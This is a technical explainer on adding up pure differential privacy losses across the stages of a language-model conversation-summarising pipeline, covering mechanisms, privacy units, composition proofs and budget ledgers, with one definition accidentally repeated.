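# Adding up pure differential privacy losses across the stages of a language model pipeline

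## Privacy loss, its units and the stages of a language model pipeline

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that any given result of a computation on sensitive data is nearly as likely whether or not one particular person's data went in. The computation achieves this by adding randomness to its result. Someone who sees the result can learn about the population but very little about any one person in it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition and is an updated version of the 2006 conference paper that introduced it. The US Census Bureau was the first to use a variant publicly on a large scale, in a mapping tool named OnTheMap, and browser makers later adopted the idea for collecting usage statistics.

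Differential privacy has a new use in language model pipelines. A chatbot provider may want to know what people use the chatbot for, and may have a model group millions of conversations by topic, pick out common keywords and write a short description of each group. Several of these steps read the same conversations. Each step can have its own privacy guarantee, expressed as a number, epsilon, and the simplest way to assess the privacy of the whole pipeline is to add the epsilons. The sum is meaningful only if every epsilon measures the same thing, so epsilon must be defined carefully.

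### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one protected unit: say, one conversation that is in D and missing from D′. These are neighbouring datasets. A randomised algorithm M, usually known as a mechanism, satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

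The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The definition assumes nothing about how the data arose or what an observer already knows, so the bound holds even for an observer who has seen every other record.

A deterministic computation can pass this test only if it gives the same answer on every dataset. If it gives different answers on two datasets, then changing one into the other a record at a time must at some point produce two neighbours with different answers. The answer on one neighbour has probability 1 there and probability 0 on the other, and no finite epsilon allows that.

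The privacy loss of an output o is the logarithm of how much more likely o is on one dataset than on its neighbour:

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, reads this quantity as evidence. A positive loss favours D, a negative one favours D′, and at zero the output fits both equally well. Pure differential privacy means that the loss never exceeds epsilon for any output, however rare. In ordinary numbers:

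| Epsilon | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest belief in D, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

An observer who starts undecided stays nearly undecided when epsilon is 0.1, but could become nearly certain when epsilon is 10. Epsilon is an upper bound on the privacy loss, so a mechanism may leak much less.

Approximate differential privacy relaxes the inequality by a small additive probability, delta:

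Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Steinke treats delta as a failure probability and suggests values such as one in a million or less, alongside an epsilon near 1. The relaxation allows useful mechanisms that the pure definition excludes. The standard example is Gaussian noise, whose privacy loss has no upper limit but is very rarely large. The relaxation also allows bad mechanisms if delta is chosen carelessly. For example, a mechanism that publishes each record verbatim with probability delta and otherwise prints nothing satisfies the approximate definition with epsilon equal to zero. On a million records with a delta of 10^−5, it exposes ten people on average. Dwork and colleagues objected to this kind of "lottery", and pure differential privacy rules it out at any finite epsilon.

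### Three pure mechanisms

**Randomised response** is a survey technique that Warner published in 1965, long before the definition existed. Each respondent holds a secret yes or no, reports it truthfully with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and reports the opposite otherwise. For either report, the probabilities under "yes" and under "no" differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. With ε = ln 3, about 1.1, people tell the truth three times in four; if 40 of 100 respondents then report "yes", the analyst can correct for the noise and estimate that 30 of them really meant it.

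**The Laplace mechanism** adds noise to a number. Its scale depends on the sensitivity Δ of the query, which is the most that one protected unit can change the true answer. The mechanism releases

f(D) + Y, where Y has density (1/2b) × exp(−|y|/b) and b = Δ/ε.

Moving from D to D′ shifts the true answer by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. One conversation changes a count of conversations about tax by at most 1, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise has scale 1 and moves the count by more than 3 in only about 5% of releases. The error does not depend on the number of conversations. When one unit can affect several counts, Δ is the sum of the changes. Randomised response estimates the same count with a standard deviation larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of people, but nobody has to reveal their true answer.

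**The exponential mechanism** handles choices, where adding noise to the answer would make no sense. Every option r has a score u(D, r), and the mechanism picks r with probability proportional to

exp( ε × u(D, r) / (2Δ) ),

where Δ is now the most that one unit can change any score. The 2 is there because a change in the data acts twice: it shifts the score of the chosen option, and it shifts the total by which the mechanism divides to obtain probabilities. Each effect can use up half of epsilon. Between a keyword that 30 conversations mention and one that 28 mention, at an epsilon of 1, the mechanism picks the more common keyword 73% of the time.

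This last mechanism suits text generation because a language model already samples its next token with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. If the scores are sums over private documents, and the system clips each document's contribution, ordinary sampling becomes the exponential mechanism. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of privacy accounting for systems that answer questions from a private corpus, describes a synthetic document generator that works this way.

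### What one epsilon protects

So far the protected unit has been one conversation. It could also be a token, a document or a person, and the same mechanism would then have a different epsilon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the unit part of the definition of differential privacy. Its glossary entry *unit of privacy* describes the unit as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets", wording taken from NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March of that year.

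The distinction between per-document and per-person privacy matters most when one person contributes many documents. Suppose a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy per document and someone owns m documents. Removing one document changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all m, one at a time, changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε). A guarantee of ε per document is therefore a guarantee of mε for the person, a property called group privacy.

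Zhang considers a patient with twenty records in a corpus that has a document-level epsilon of 10. The patient's epsilon is therefore 200, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 10^87 and makes the guarantee meaningless. This upper bound holds for every mechanism, and analyzing a particular mechanism may give a smaller one. Approximate guarantees degrade faster, because delta grows geometrically with the number of documents. At a document-level epsilon of 10 and delta of 10^−4, a person with two documents has a delta of about 2.2, which provides no guarantee because it is above 1.

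A designer who wants a per-person epsilon can cap each person's contribution at m documents and run the mechanism at ε/m per document, or merge everything a person wrote into a single record. Both methods require a list of who owns which document, which public benchmarks often lack. In ChatDoctor, a set of patient–doctor conversations used to test private retrieval, each conversation is a document, and the evaluations that Zhang examined do not report how many belong to the same patient.

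Even with the unit fixed, "differ in one unit" has two meanings. Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one relation, both datasets have the same number of records, and one record has different contents. Replacing a record takes two steps, removing it and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for add-or-remove implies one of 2ε for replace-one. A replace-one guarantee usually carries over to add-or-remove with the same ε, because replacing a record with an empty one simulates removing it, provided the algorithm accepts empty records.

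Topic counts illustrate the factor of two. Suppose each conversation belongs to exactly one topic, and we release the size of each topic with Laplace noise of scale 1. Removing a conversation lowers one size by 1, so epsilon is 1. Swapping a tax conversation for a cooking conversation lowers one size by 1 and raises another by 1, for a total change of 2, so epsilon is 2. With a single count, epsilon is the same under both relations, since a swap can change the count by at most 1. The conversion therefore gives a safe bound that is sometimes twice as high as necessary.

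Published work uses both relations. Of the five private retrieval systems in Zhang's comparison, three define neighbours by adding or removing a unit, one by replacing a person's data, and the fifth defines them as differing in "one data point" but uses replacement in its proof. Steinke notes that losses can be added up under either relation, as long as the analysis uses only one. A pipeline that takes its clustering step from one paper and its text generator from another can easily mix the two. If the clustering has an epsilon of 1 under add-or-remove and the generator has an epsilon of 1 under replace-one, the pair has an epsilon of up to 3 under replace-one, not 2.

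### The stages of a typical pipeline

The chatbot provider's pipeline has a fairly standard form, and the version here follows *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google Research. Its protected unit is one conversation, under add-or-remove adjacency.

| Step | What it reads | What it releases | Own privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed: turn each conversation into a vector | Conversations | Nothing | None |
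| Cluster: find the centres of groups of similar vectors | Vectors | Noisy centres | Yes |
| Assign: put each conversation in the nearest group | Vectors and released centres | Nothing | None |
| Size: count the conversations in each group | Assignments | Noisy sizes | Yes |
| Keywords: count keywords within each group | Conversations | Most frequent keywords by noisy count | Yes |
| Summarise: write a description of each group | Released keywords | Text | None |

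The noise in the middle of this pipeline addresses a weakness described in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems. A single record can move the centres of an ordinary clustering a long way, and a single conversation can change a summary arbitrarily if the model writes it from the raw text.

Embedding reads private data but adds no privacy loss by itself. The embedding model processes each conversation separately and its weights do not depend on the corpus, so removing a conversation removes one vector and leaves the others unchanged. Neighbouring sets of conversations therefore become neighbouring sets of vectors, and the privacy guarantee of the clustering step also holds for the conversations. This argument would fail if the provider had first fine-tuned the embedding model on the same conversations, since one conversation could then change every vector. The argument also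 requires the vectors to stay inside the system. Assigning conversations to clusters adds no privacy loss under the same conditions.

The steps that add to the privacy loss use the Laplace mechanism or something close to it. Each conversation belongs to one group, so it changes one group size by 1, and noise of scale 1/ε suffices. For the keywords, a language model picks up to five from a fixed list for each conversation, so one conversation can alter five counts and the noise needs scale 5/ε. The clustering algorithm that Liu and colleagues chose has a delta above zero, which makes their overall guarantee approximate. A provider who wants a pure total needs a pure clustering step as well. If the provider draws up the keyword list from the same private conversations instead of from public text, that step also needs its own epsilon.

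Summarising adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing, meaning computation on a differentially private output that does not read the private data again. The provider can use a model of any capability and run it a thousand times on the same keywords without raising epsilon. This holds because the model's input is restricted. In a baseline from *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the summarising model receives only public keywords and a noisy group size. The prompt also tells it not to invent names or quotes and not to claim to have read raw records, which may improve the text but does not provide the privacy. If someone later adds sample conversations to the prompt to make the summaries livelier, the step reads private data again and the guarantee no longer covers it.

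Other pipelines use different steps but follow the same outline. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) find a common pattern in which a language model annotates each record and a second step aggregates the annotations and protects the result. Most of the privacy loss arises in the aggregation, where results that depend on many people's records leave the system.

The promise covers only what leaves the system. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues applies only to the set of summaries. To measure quality, they also kept a map from each conversation to its summary. Publishing this map would violate differential privacy, and they never release it. The provider's own staff and servers still handle the raw text.

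Within that limit, three noisy releases about the same conversations remain, each with its own epsilon, and an observer sees their combined effect. Steinke illustrates why separate guarantees are not enough with an employer who receives a regularly updated count of staff getting prenatal care. The count rises by one on the day a new employee starts. Comparing the counts from before and after that day reveals that she is pregnant, though either count alone reveals almost nothing about her. Adding independent noise to each count blurs the difference, but two noisy counts still reveal more than one.

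In differential privacy, an accountant is the rule or software that combines the losses of all the stages into one total. Its input is a list such as 1 for clustering, 0.5 for sizes and 1.5 for keywords, all for the same unit and neighbouring relation. The total gives a single guarantee that covers everything the pipeline releases.

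## Proofs that pure privacy losses add, and the accountant they justify

The chatbot provider has an epsilon for each stage that reads the conversations and wants one epsilon for the whole pipeline. The sum of the stage epsilons is a valid answer by the basic composition theorem, which can be proved in a few lines. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) credits the theorem to the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith that introduced differential privacy.

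### Why the losses add

Suppose stage M₁ reads the dataset D and releases an output a, and stage M₂ reads both D and a and releases b. In the provider's pipeline, a could be the noisy cluster centres and b the noisy group sizes. M₁ satisfies pure differential privacy with ε₁, and M₂ satisfies it with ε₂ for every value of a it could receive.

The probability of seeing a particular pair (a, b) factorises:

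Pr[(a, b) from D] = Pr[M₁(D) = a] × Pr[M₂(D, a) = b].

The same formula holds for the neighbour D′, with the same a and b. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L(a, b) = ln( Pr[M₁(D) = a] / Pr[M₁(D′) = a] ) + ln( Pr[M₂(D, a) = b] / Pr[M₂(D′, a) = b] ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

M₂ may use a in any way, because a is fixed when we compare the probabilities of this one pair on D and on D′. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs in a set S gives the inequality in the definition of differential privacy. With continuous noise, such as Laplace noise, densities replace probabilities. For k stages, we treat the first two as a single stage with privacy loss ε₁ + ε₂, combine it with the next stage in the same way, and continue until the total is ε₁ + … + ε_k.

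The proof requires ε₂ to hold for every possible a. Suppose an early stage releases a number that sets how many keywords each conversation may contribute. If the keyword stage always adds noise suited to five keywords and the released number is ten, the keyword stage's true epsilon is twice the stated one.

The proof also requires fresh randomness in every stage. Suppose the provider publishes a noisy count of tax conversations on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the software starts its random number generator from the same seed both times. Both counts then contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other gives the exact change. The pair therefore has no finite epsilon, even though each count has one by itself.

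Steinke proves the theorem for stages that run independently. Data analysts need the version in which later stages depend on earlier outputs. That version underlies PINQ, a Microsoft Research system that lets analysts query private data without seeing it. McSherry (2009) describes PINQ in *Privacy Integrated Queries* and observes that losses are "at worst additive", so software can track them while the analyst works. A shorter journal version, McSherry (2010), states the theorem for computations that depend arbitrarily on earlier results.

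### Free steps and disjoint data

Post-processing costs nothing, and the proof is shorter still. Let f be any function of a private output, and let T be the set of outputs that f sends into S. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S].

If f makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples words, the inequality holds for each fixed set of choices and therefore for their average. We can also get the result by treating f as an extra stage. Since f never reads the private data, its output has the same distribution on D and D′ for any fixed input. Its privacy loss is therefore zero, and the total stays the same.

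Parallel composition concerns stages that read different records. Suppose a rule assigns each conversation to one part of the dataset based only on that conversation and outputs already released, and each stage M_i reads only part i. Adding or removing one conversation then changes only one part, say part j. In the ratio of joint probabilities, every factor except the one for M_j equals 1, so the total loss is at most ε_j. The conversation could belong to any part, so the guarantee is the largest of the epsilons.

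In an ordinary clustering, removing one conversation can move the centres and push other conversations into different clusters. Several clusters then change, and the proof fails. The provider avoids this by assigning each conversation to the nearest released noisy centre.

The total privacy loss also depends on the neighbouring relation. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one conversation, two parts can change instead of one. The loss is then up to the sum of the two largest epsilons, if each epsilon holds under add-or-remove.

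### A privacy guarantee that does not add

Some reasonable definitions of privacy lack this property. Pufferfish is a family of definitions that limit how much an output can change an attacker's beliefs. The designer lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs an attacker might start with, and a release may change the attacker's odds by at most a factor of e^ε. Pufferfish is appealing because it can handle people whose data are related. If one person has an infectious disease, their relatives' records give clues about it, and deleting the person's own record does not remove those clues.

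Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct mechanisms that leak nothing by the Pufferfish measure when run once and soon reveal everything when run repeatedly. One of them works as follows for three people who each hold a secret yes or no. The attacker believes that each answer is a fair coin flip. On each run, the mechanism flips a coin of its own and releases one of two things:

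- whether person 2 and person 3 each gave the same answer as person 1, or
- whether the number of yeses is odd or even.

Suppose the true answers are yes, no, yes. From the comparison, the attacker learns that person 2 differs from person 1 and person 3 agrees with person 1, which leaves yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. Both are equally likely, so the attacker still gives each person even odds of having answered yes. The parity alone also leaves each person at even odds, so the Pufferfish epsilon of a single run is zero. An attacker who sees both outputs also knows that the number of yeses is even, which rules out no-yes-no and exposes all three answers. Seeing both outputs takes three runs on average, and the epsilons of three runs add up to zero.

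The factorisation fails because Pufferfish probabilities average over the data as well as the mechanism's random choices. After the first output, the three answers no longer look like independent coin flips to the attacker, but the guarantee for the next run still assumes that they do. Differential privacy compares two fixed datasets, so it has no distribution over the data to update. Under differential privacy, this mechanism has no finite epsilon, because changing person 1's answer makes the comparison that the attacker saw impossible.

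Bai and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many possible datasets and outputs, mechanisms whose Pufferfish epsilons add must satisfy extra inequalities between output probabilities on individual datasets. If those inequalities must also hold after post-processing, then each one that isn't redundant must have the same form as the inequality in differential privacy. A designer who wants both the Pufferfish guarantee and a simple sum therefore has to start from a differentially private mechanism and convert its epsilon to a Pufferfish epsilon, which is larger where people's records influence each other strongly.

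The sum of differential privacy losses remains a valid bound when records are related, but it covers only the effect of including one unit's own record. If k related records need protection together, group privacy multiplies the bound by k.

### Why the sum cannot be smaller

No general formula can give a smaller pure total than the sum of the stages' epsilons, as randomised response shows. Suppose one person's secret answer is yes in D and no in D′, and each of k stages reports it by randomised response with the same ε. If every report is "yes", each contributes a privacy loss of exactly ε, so the total is exactly kε.

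With four reports at a privacy loss of 0.25 each, all four are "yes" with probability 10.0% if the truth is yes and 3.7% if it is no. The ratio is 2.72, or e¹, matching the summed loss of 1.

Randomised response is also the worst case among pure mechanisms, by a theorem of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath that Rogers and colleagues use throughout their proofs. Let P and Q be the output distributions of any ε-private mechanism on D and D′. Define two new distributions:

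A = (e^ε P − Q) / (e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε Q − P) / (e^ε − 1).

Let P and Q be a mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets D and D′, and for ε > 0 define A = (e^ε P − Q)/(e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε Q − P)/(e^ε − 1). Pure differential privacy guarantees that A and B are never negative, and each sums to 1, so both are probability distributions. Suppose we run ε-randomised response on the question "is the dataset D?", then draw an output from A if the report is yes and from B if it is no. The output has distribution P when the dataset is D and Q when it is D′. The mechanism is therefore equivalent to randomised response followed by post-processing, so k pure stages can never leak more than k randomised responses with the same epsilons.

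A smaller total is possible when we know more about the stages than their epsilons. In Steinke's example of a set of noisy counts, the worst case occurs only if two neighbouring datasets differ in every count, and sometimes no such pair exists. If a provider publishes five counts and one conversation can affect at most two of them, Laplace noise of scale 2/ε on each count gives a total of ε. Treating the counts as five separate stages would require scale 5/ε for the same total.

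The outputs with the largest loss are also rare. For k Laplace releases, the loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2^−k. Forty randomised responses at ε = 0.25 each have losses that sum to 10, and the all-truthful output that reaches this total has a probability of about one in ten billion. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2022) notes that the sum cannot be improved if the total must also be pure. An accountant that accepts a small delta can ignore such outputs, which is how advanced and optimal composition get smaller totals.

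### The accountant as a ledger

These theorems justify a simple accountant that keeps a list of entries. Before any stage runs, the data owner fixes a total budget, a protected unit and a neighbouring relation. Then, for each proposed stage:

1. The analyst declares the stage's name, epsilon, unit, neighbouring relation and the subset of the data it reads.
2. If the unit or relation differs from the ledger's, the software converts the epsilon. If no valid conversion exists, or the stage has no pure epsilon, the software refuses the stage.
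3. The software computes what the total would be with the new entry. It adds up the epsilons of all stages that read the whole dataset. For each division of the data into disjoint parts, it adds up the epsilons within each part and takes the largest of these subtotals.
4. If the new total exceeds the budget, the software refuses the stage, which never touches the data.
5. Otherwise the software writes the entry, runs the stage and releases the output.

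A step that reads only released outputs needs no entry. The software writes each entry before running the stage because a stage that crashes might already have exposed some output. PINQ, a prototype of 613 lines of C#, likewise assesses a query's privacy loss, compares it with the remaining allowance and reduces the allowance before executing the query. *lecture 7 composition*, a set of teaching slides from the open-source differential privacy project OpenDP, gives the same rule in two lines, which say to answer the query and subtract the requested epsilon if it fits, and otherwise to return a blank.

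The decision in step 4 uses only declared numbers, never the data, so a refusal reveals nothing about any conversation. But if an analyst's code can run inside a stage and spend budget only when a certain person's record is present, the refusal of a later stage would show that the person is in the dataset.

For example, a pipeline might divide a privacy budget of 1 among four private stages, with 0.25 for each. The stages find cluster centres, count the conversations in each cluster, count how many conversations a safety filter flagged across the whole dataset, and find common keywords in each of 20 clusters. A language model then writes the summaries. Neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one conversation.

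| Stage | Epsilon | Unit | Relation | Data subset | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | 0.25 | Conversation | Add-or-remove | All | 0.25 |
| Cluster sizes | 0.25 | Conversation | Add-or-remove | All | 0.50 |
| Flagged count | 0.25 | Conversation | Add-or-remove | All | 0.75 |
| Keywords, cluster 1 | 0.25 | Conversation | Add-or-remove | Cluster 1 | 1.00 |
| Keywords, clusters 2 to 20 | 0.25 each | Conversation | Add-or-remove | One cluster each | 1.00 |
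| Summaries | No entry | | | Released keywords only | 1.00 |

The keyword stage runs 20 times, but its loss of 0.25 counts only once because the released centres place each conversation in exactly one cluster. Adding the losses from all 20 runs would give a total of 5.75, which is a valid but very loose upper bound. It allows a likelihood ratio of about 314, compared with 2.72 for a total of 1.

Parallel composition also makes the keywords more useful. One conversation can add up to five keywords, so at an epsilon of 0.25 each keyword count needs Laplace noise of scale 20. Without parallel composition, the provider would have to split the 0.25 among 20 clusters to keep the total at 1. Each run would get 0.0125, and the noise scale would rise to 400, enough to hide a keyword that appears in 300 conversations.

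Another count at 0.1 would bring the total to 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the software rejects it. The provider can raise the budget, but it can then guarantee only the higher limit on privacy loss.

### Entries that make the total wrong

The arithmetic is simple, so a wrong total nearly always comes from a missing or mislabelled entry.

Unlogged retries make the accountant's total too low. Suppose the keywords for cluster 7 look dull, and an engineer runs the stage again and publishes the better list. The published list is a function of both lists, so the privacy losses of both runs count. The subtotal for cluster 7 rises to 0.5 and the pipeline's total to 1.25. Deleting the first list does not reduce these totals, because the decision to delete it depended on its contents.

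Some retries do use less of the privacy budget. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that flips a coin and either releases a count with Laplace noise or prints a blank. The blank reveals nothing about the data, so after a blank the analyst can run another stage on the same budget. Their framework, output differential privacy, assigns different epsilons to different outputs and counts the epsilon of the output that occurred. The total is still an ordinary differential privacy guarantee. The method can also recover budget when an iterative algorithm stops early or a result turns out to be useless. It requires a proof for the particular mechanism, which an engineer's judgement that the first list "didn't count" cannot replace. Hartmann and colleagues checked their composition theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, because earlier published composition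 theorems had contained mistakes.

Rogers and colleagues describe a loop that keeps asking noisy counting questions until an answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can state its epsilon in advance because it could run for any number of rounds. The ledger handles this safely as long as the software checks the budget before every round. A bigger problem arises when the number of stages depends on the raw data. If a pipeline runs one keyword stage for every language in the corpus, the presence of a Faroese section reveals that someone wrote in Faroese, however much noise the section contains. The list of languages has to come from public information or from a differentially private stage with its own ledger entry.

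**Tuning on private data.** If an engineer reads 50 private conversations to improve the keyword prompt, that stage adds no noise and has no finite epsilon, and its result affects every later stage through the prompt. The same is true if the engineer compares ten prompts by their exact scores on the private conversations. The engineer can instead tune on public text, or choose among the ten prompts with the exponential mechanism and log its epsilon.

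An epsilon of 0.25 per conversation can't be added directly to an epsilon of 0.25 per person, because the units differ. McSherry's rule for converting between units uses the stability of a transformation, which is the largest number of output records that can change when one input record changes. If a transformation has stability c, a stage with an epsilon of ε per output record has an epsilon of cε per input record. For example, cutting each conversation into at most five passages has stability 5, so a stage with an epsilon of 0.25 per passage has an epsilon of 1.25 per conversation. Filtering records has stability 1, and grouping them by a key has stability 2. An unrestricted join between two tables has unbounded stability, because one record can match any number of others, so a ledger has to reject it.

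Protecting people instead of conversations also means that the clusters are no longer disjoint, because one person's conversations can fall into several of them. Someone with conversations in six clusters could have a privacy loss of up to 1.5 in the keyword stage, even if each run had an epsilon of 0.25 per person.

Stages that add Gaussian noise have no finite pure epsilon, and neither do keyword searches without a fixed list, so both need a delta. In such a search, a word that only one conversation contains can appear in the output if that conversation is present but not if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. The usual remedy is to release only words whose noisy count passes a threshold, and delta is then the chance that a word from a single conversation gets through. If each conversation contributes one word and the noise is Laplace with scale 4, a threshold of about 54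 lowers that chance to one in a million.

Such stages do not fit a pure ledger, but adding a column for delta accommodates them, and the deltas add up just as the epsilons do. Rogers and colleagues explain why by treating a stage with parameters ε and δ as a pure stage with the same ε that, with probability δ, reveals the secret outright. The chance that this happens in at least one stage is at most the sum of the deltas. If the provider replaced its keyword stage with an open-vocabulary one at an epsilon of 0.25 and a delta of 10^−6, the pipeline's guarantee would be an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10^−6. The software then refuses any stage that would push either total over its limit.

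### Choosing the epsilons along the way

The example fixed every epsilon in advance. In practice, an analyst might look at the noisy cluster sizes, decide that one large cluster should have a more accurate keyword list, and use an epsilon of 0.4 for it instead of 0.25. That epsilon then depends on an earlier output. Rogers and colleagues point out that earlier composition theorems assumed the number of stages and their parameters were fixed from the start, a condition that people using the theorems generally overlooked.

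They define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter takes a preset budget and halts the computation before the total loss can exceed it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss so far. They prove that simply adding up the epsilons is valid for both.

The proof for pure privacy barely changes when the analyst chooses the second epsilon, ε₂(a), after seeing a. This choice depends only on a, so it is the same whether the dataset is D or D′. For every pair of outputs, the loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂(a). The second stage runs only if this sum is within the budget, so the loss is within the budget for every possible sequence of outputs, which means the ledger is already a filter.

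Advanced composition does not have this property. Its smaller total relies on large losses being unlikely on average, and Rogers and colleagues show that applying the formula to epsilons chosen along the way can give invalid bounds. Valid filters of that kind exist, but their bounds are somewhat looser. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool that measures privacy loss while a program runs, reports that choosing parameters adaptively does not loosen the bound when they add up, but gives slightly worse constants under advanced composition.

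Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, ask which accounting methods allow this flexibility with a free filter, one whose budget is itself the guarantee for the whole interaction. They treat a filter as tracking the remaining budget. After a stage with privacy loss ε₁, a pure filter with budget ε has ε − ε₁ left, so the loss plus the remainder never exceeds the original budget. They prove that any update rule with this property gives a free filter.

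The most precise accountants track the full distribution of the privacy loss. Regehr and colleagues show that a filter that checks this distribution against a budget before each stage can fail, even if every stage is pure. After one stage, an analyst may have two options for the next, each of which fits the budget when checked separately. But the analyst can use the first output to pick whichever option is more revealing in that case, and the resulting mixture can exceed the budget.

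With single numbers this cannot happen, because a + max(b, c) is always the larger of a + b and a + c. Full loss distributions cannot always be ranked. Two randomised responses at 0.25 can produce a loss of 0.5, which a single one at 0.4 cannot, but if the two disagree the loss is zero. Whether the pair or the single response reveals more depends on how confident the observer needs to be.

The exact filter enforces every budget with no extra privacy loss when any two combinations of allowed stages can be ranked, and apart from some degenerate cases this condition is also necessary. Pure stages meet the condition for two rounds of interaction but not for three or more. For stages whose loss is symmetric between D and D′, however, the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. This problem doesn't arise with a pure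 budget, because the largest possible loss of several stages is the sum of their largest losses, so the exact check is the same as the ledger's.

### Stages that overlap in time

The proofs so far assume that one stage finishes before the next begins, but some stages stay open and answer questions over time. A common example is the sparse vector technique, which reports whether each of a stream of counts exceeds a hidden noisy threshold. Its privacy loss can stay fixed however many counts fall below the threshold, because the stage reuses the same secret noise. Adding a separate loss for each answer would multiply epsilon by the number of questions.

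Suppose an analyst puts some questions to an open monitoring stage, reads the output of a keyword stage, and goes back to the monitor with better questions. The monitor's guarantee was proved for someone who talks only to the monitor. In *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024) explain that this gap made the problem harder than it looks, and describe how it was solved. Vadhan and Wang first proved that pure epsilons still add when an adversary interleaves questions to several mechanisms, and Lyu extended the result to approximate guarantees. Haney and colleagues then showed that interleaving adds no privacy loss when a filter is used. The ledger therefore needs only one entry for an interactive stage, made at its full epsilon when the stage opens, and the analyst can switch freely between open stages.

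Henzinger and colleagues add the case in which the data also change during the interaction. A chatbot provider that publishes weekly summaries is in this situation, because people read the summaries and may then type something different. An adversary could also choose new records in response to earlier outputs. With a delta above zero, this adaptivity can be dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues describe a mechanism that releases a random number between 1 and 1/δ and publishes the whole dataset if the next question is that number. Someone who writes their questions in advance guesses the number with probability δ, while someone who waits for the release can repeat it. A pure guarantee excludes such a mechanism because it limits the loss for every sequence of outputs, including unlikely ones.

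The difference between pure and approximate privacy affects parallel composition. If the provider runs a separate stage on each week's new conversations, the stages use disjoint data, so the total privacy loss should be the largest epsilon of any stage. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for any number of pure stages, even when an adversary chooses the new data along the way. For approximate stages, they construct a counterexample in which the guarantee fails as the number of stages grows, and their replacement theorem requires a limit on the deltas of all the stages taken together.

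## Proofs of tighter composition theorems

Several theorems give a smaller epsilon than the sum if delta is above zero, because their proofs can then leave out the rare outputs on which every stage's loss is at its maximum. The theorems differ in how much they assume about the stages.

### The average loss of a stage

Randomised response is the worst case among pure mechanisms, so it shows how large the average loss can be. Suppose the data are D. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) the report is truthful and the loss is ε. Otherwise the loss is −ε. The average is

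ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε × tanh(ε/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to its argument for small numbers and always below 1. For a small epsilon the average is therefore about ε²/2. A stage with an epsilon of 0.25 gives a truthful report 56% of the time, and its average loss is 0.031, an eighth of the maximum.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, describe the total privacy loss as a random walk that starts at zero and moves by ε at each stage, slightly more often up than down. After forty stages at ε = 0.25, the walk's average position is 1.24 and its standard deviation is 1.57. The sum of the epsilons is 10, which the walk reaches only if every stage moves it up. The average grows in proportion to the number of stages but is small when ε is small, and the standard deviation grows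 only with the square root of the number of stages.

### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a theorem based on this observation in 2010, bounding the drift and the spread separately. Steinke gets a slightly better bound with a single argument that uses the average of an exponential of the loss, because exponentials turn sums into products. The central limit theorem is too inaccurate here. A sum of many independent losses is nearly Gaussian, but the error of that approximation shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of stages, so it is far too large when delta is one in a million.

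1. Let Z be the loss of one ε-private stage on dataset D. Z lies between −ε and ε. The average of e^(−Z) is exactly 1, because e^(−Z) is the probability of the output on D′ divided by its probability on D, and averaging this ratio over D's outputs adds up all the probabilities on D′.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, says that the average of e^(tZ) is at most exp(tm + t²ε²/2) for any number t, where m is the average of Z. With t = −1 the left side is 1, so m can be at most ε²/2.
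3. Putting this value of m back into the lemma shows that the average of e^(tZ) is at most exp( t(t+1) × ε²/2 ) for every t ≥ 0.
4. The losses of k stages add, so their exponentials multiply and the exponents of the bounds add. Writing ρ = kε²/2, the average of e^(tZ) for the total loss is at most exp( t(t+1)ρ ).
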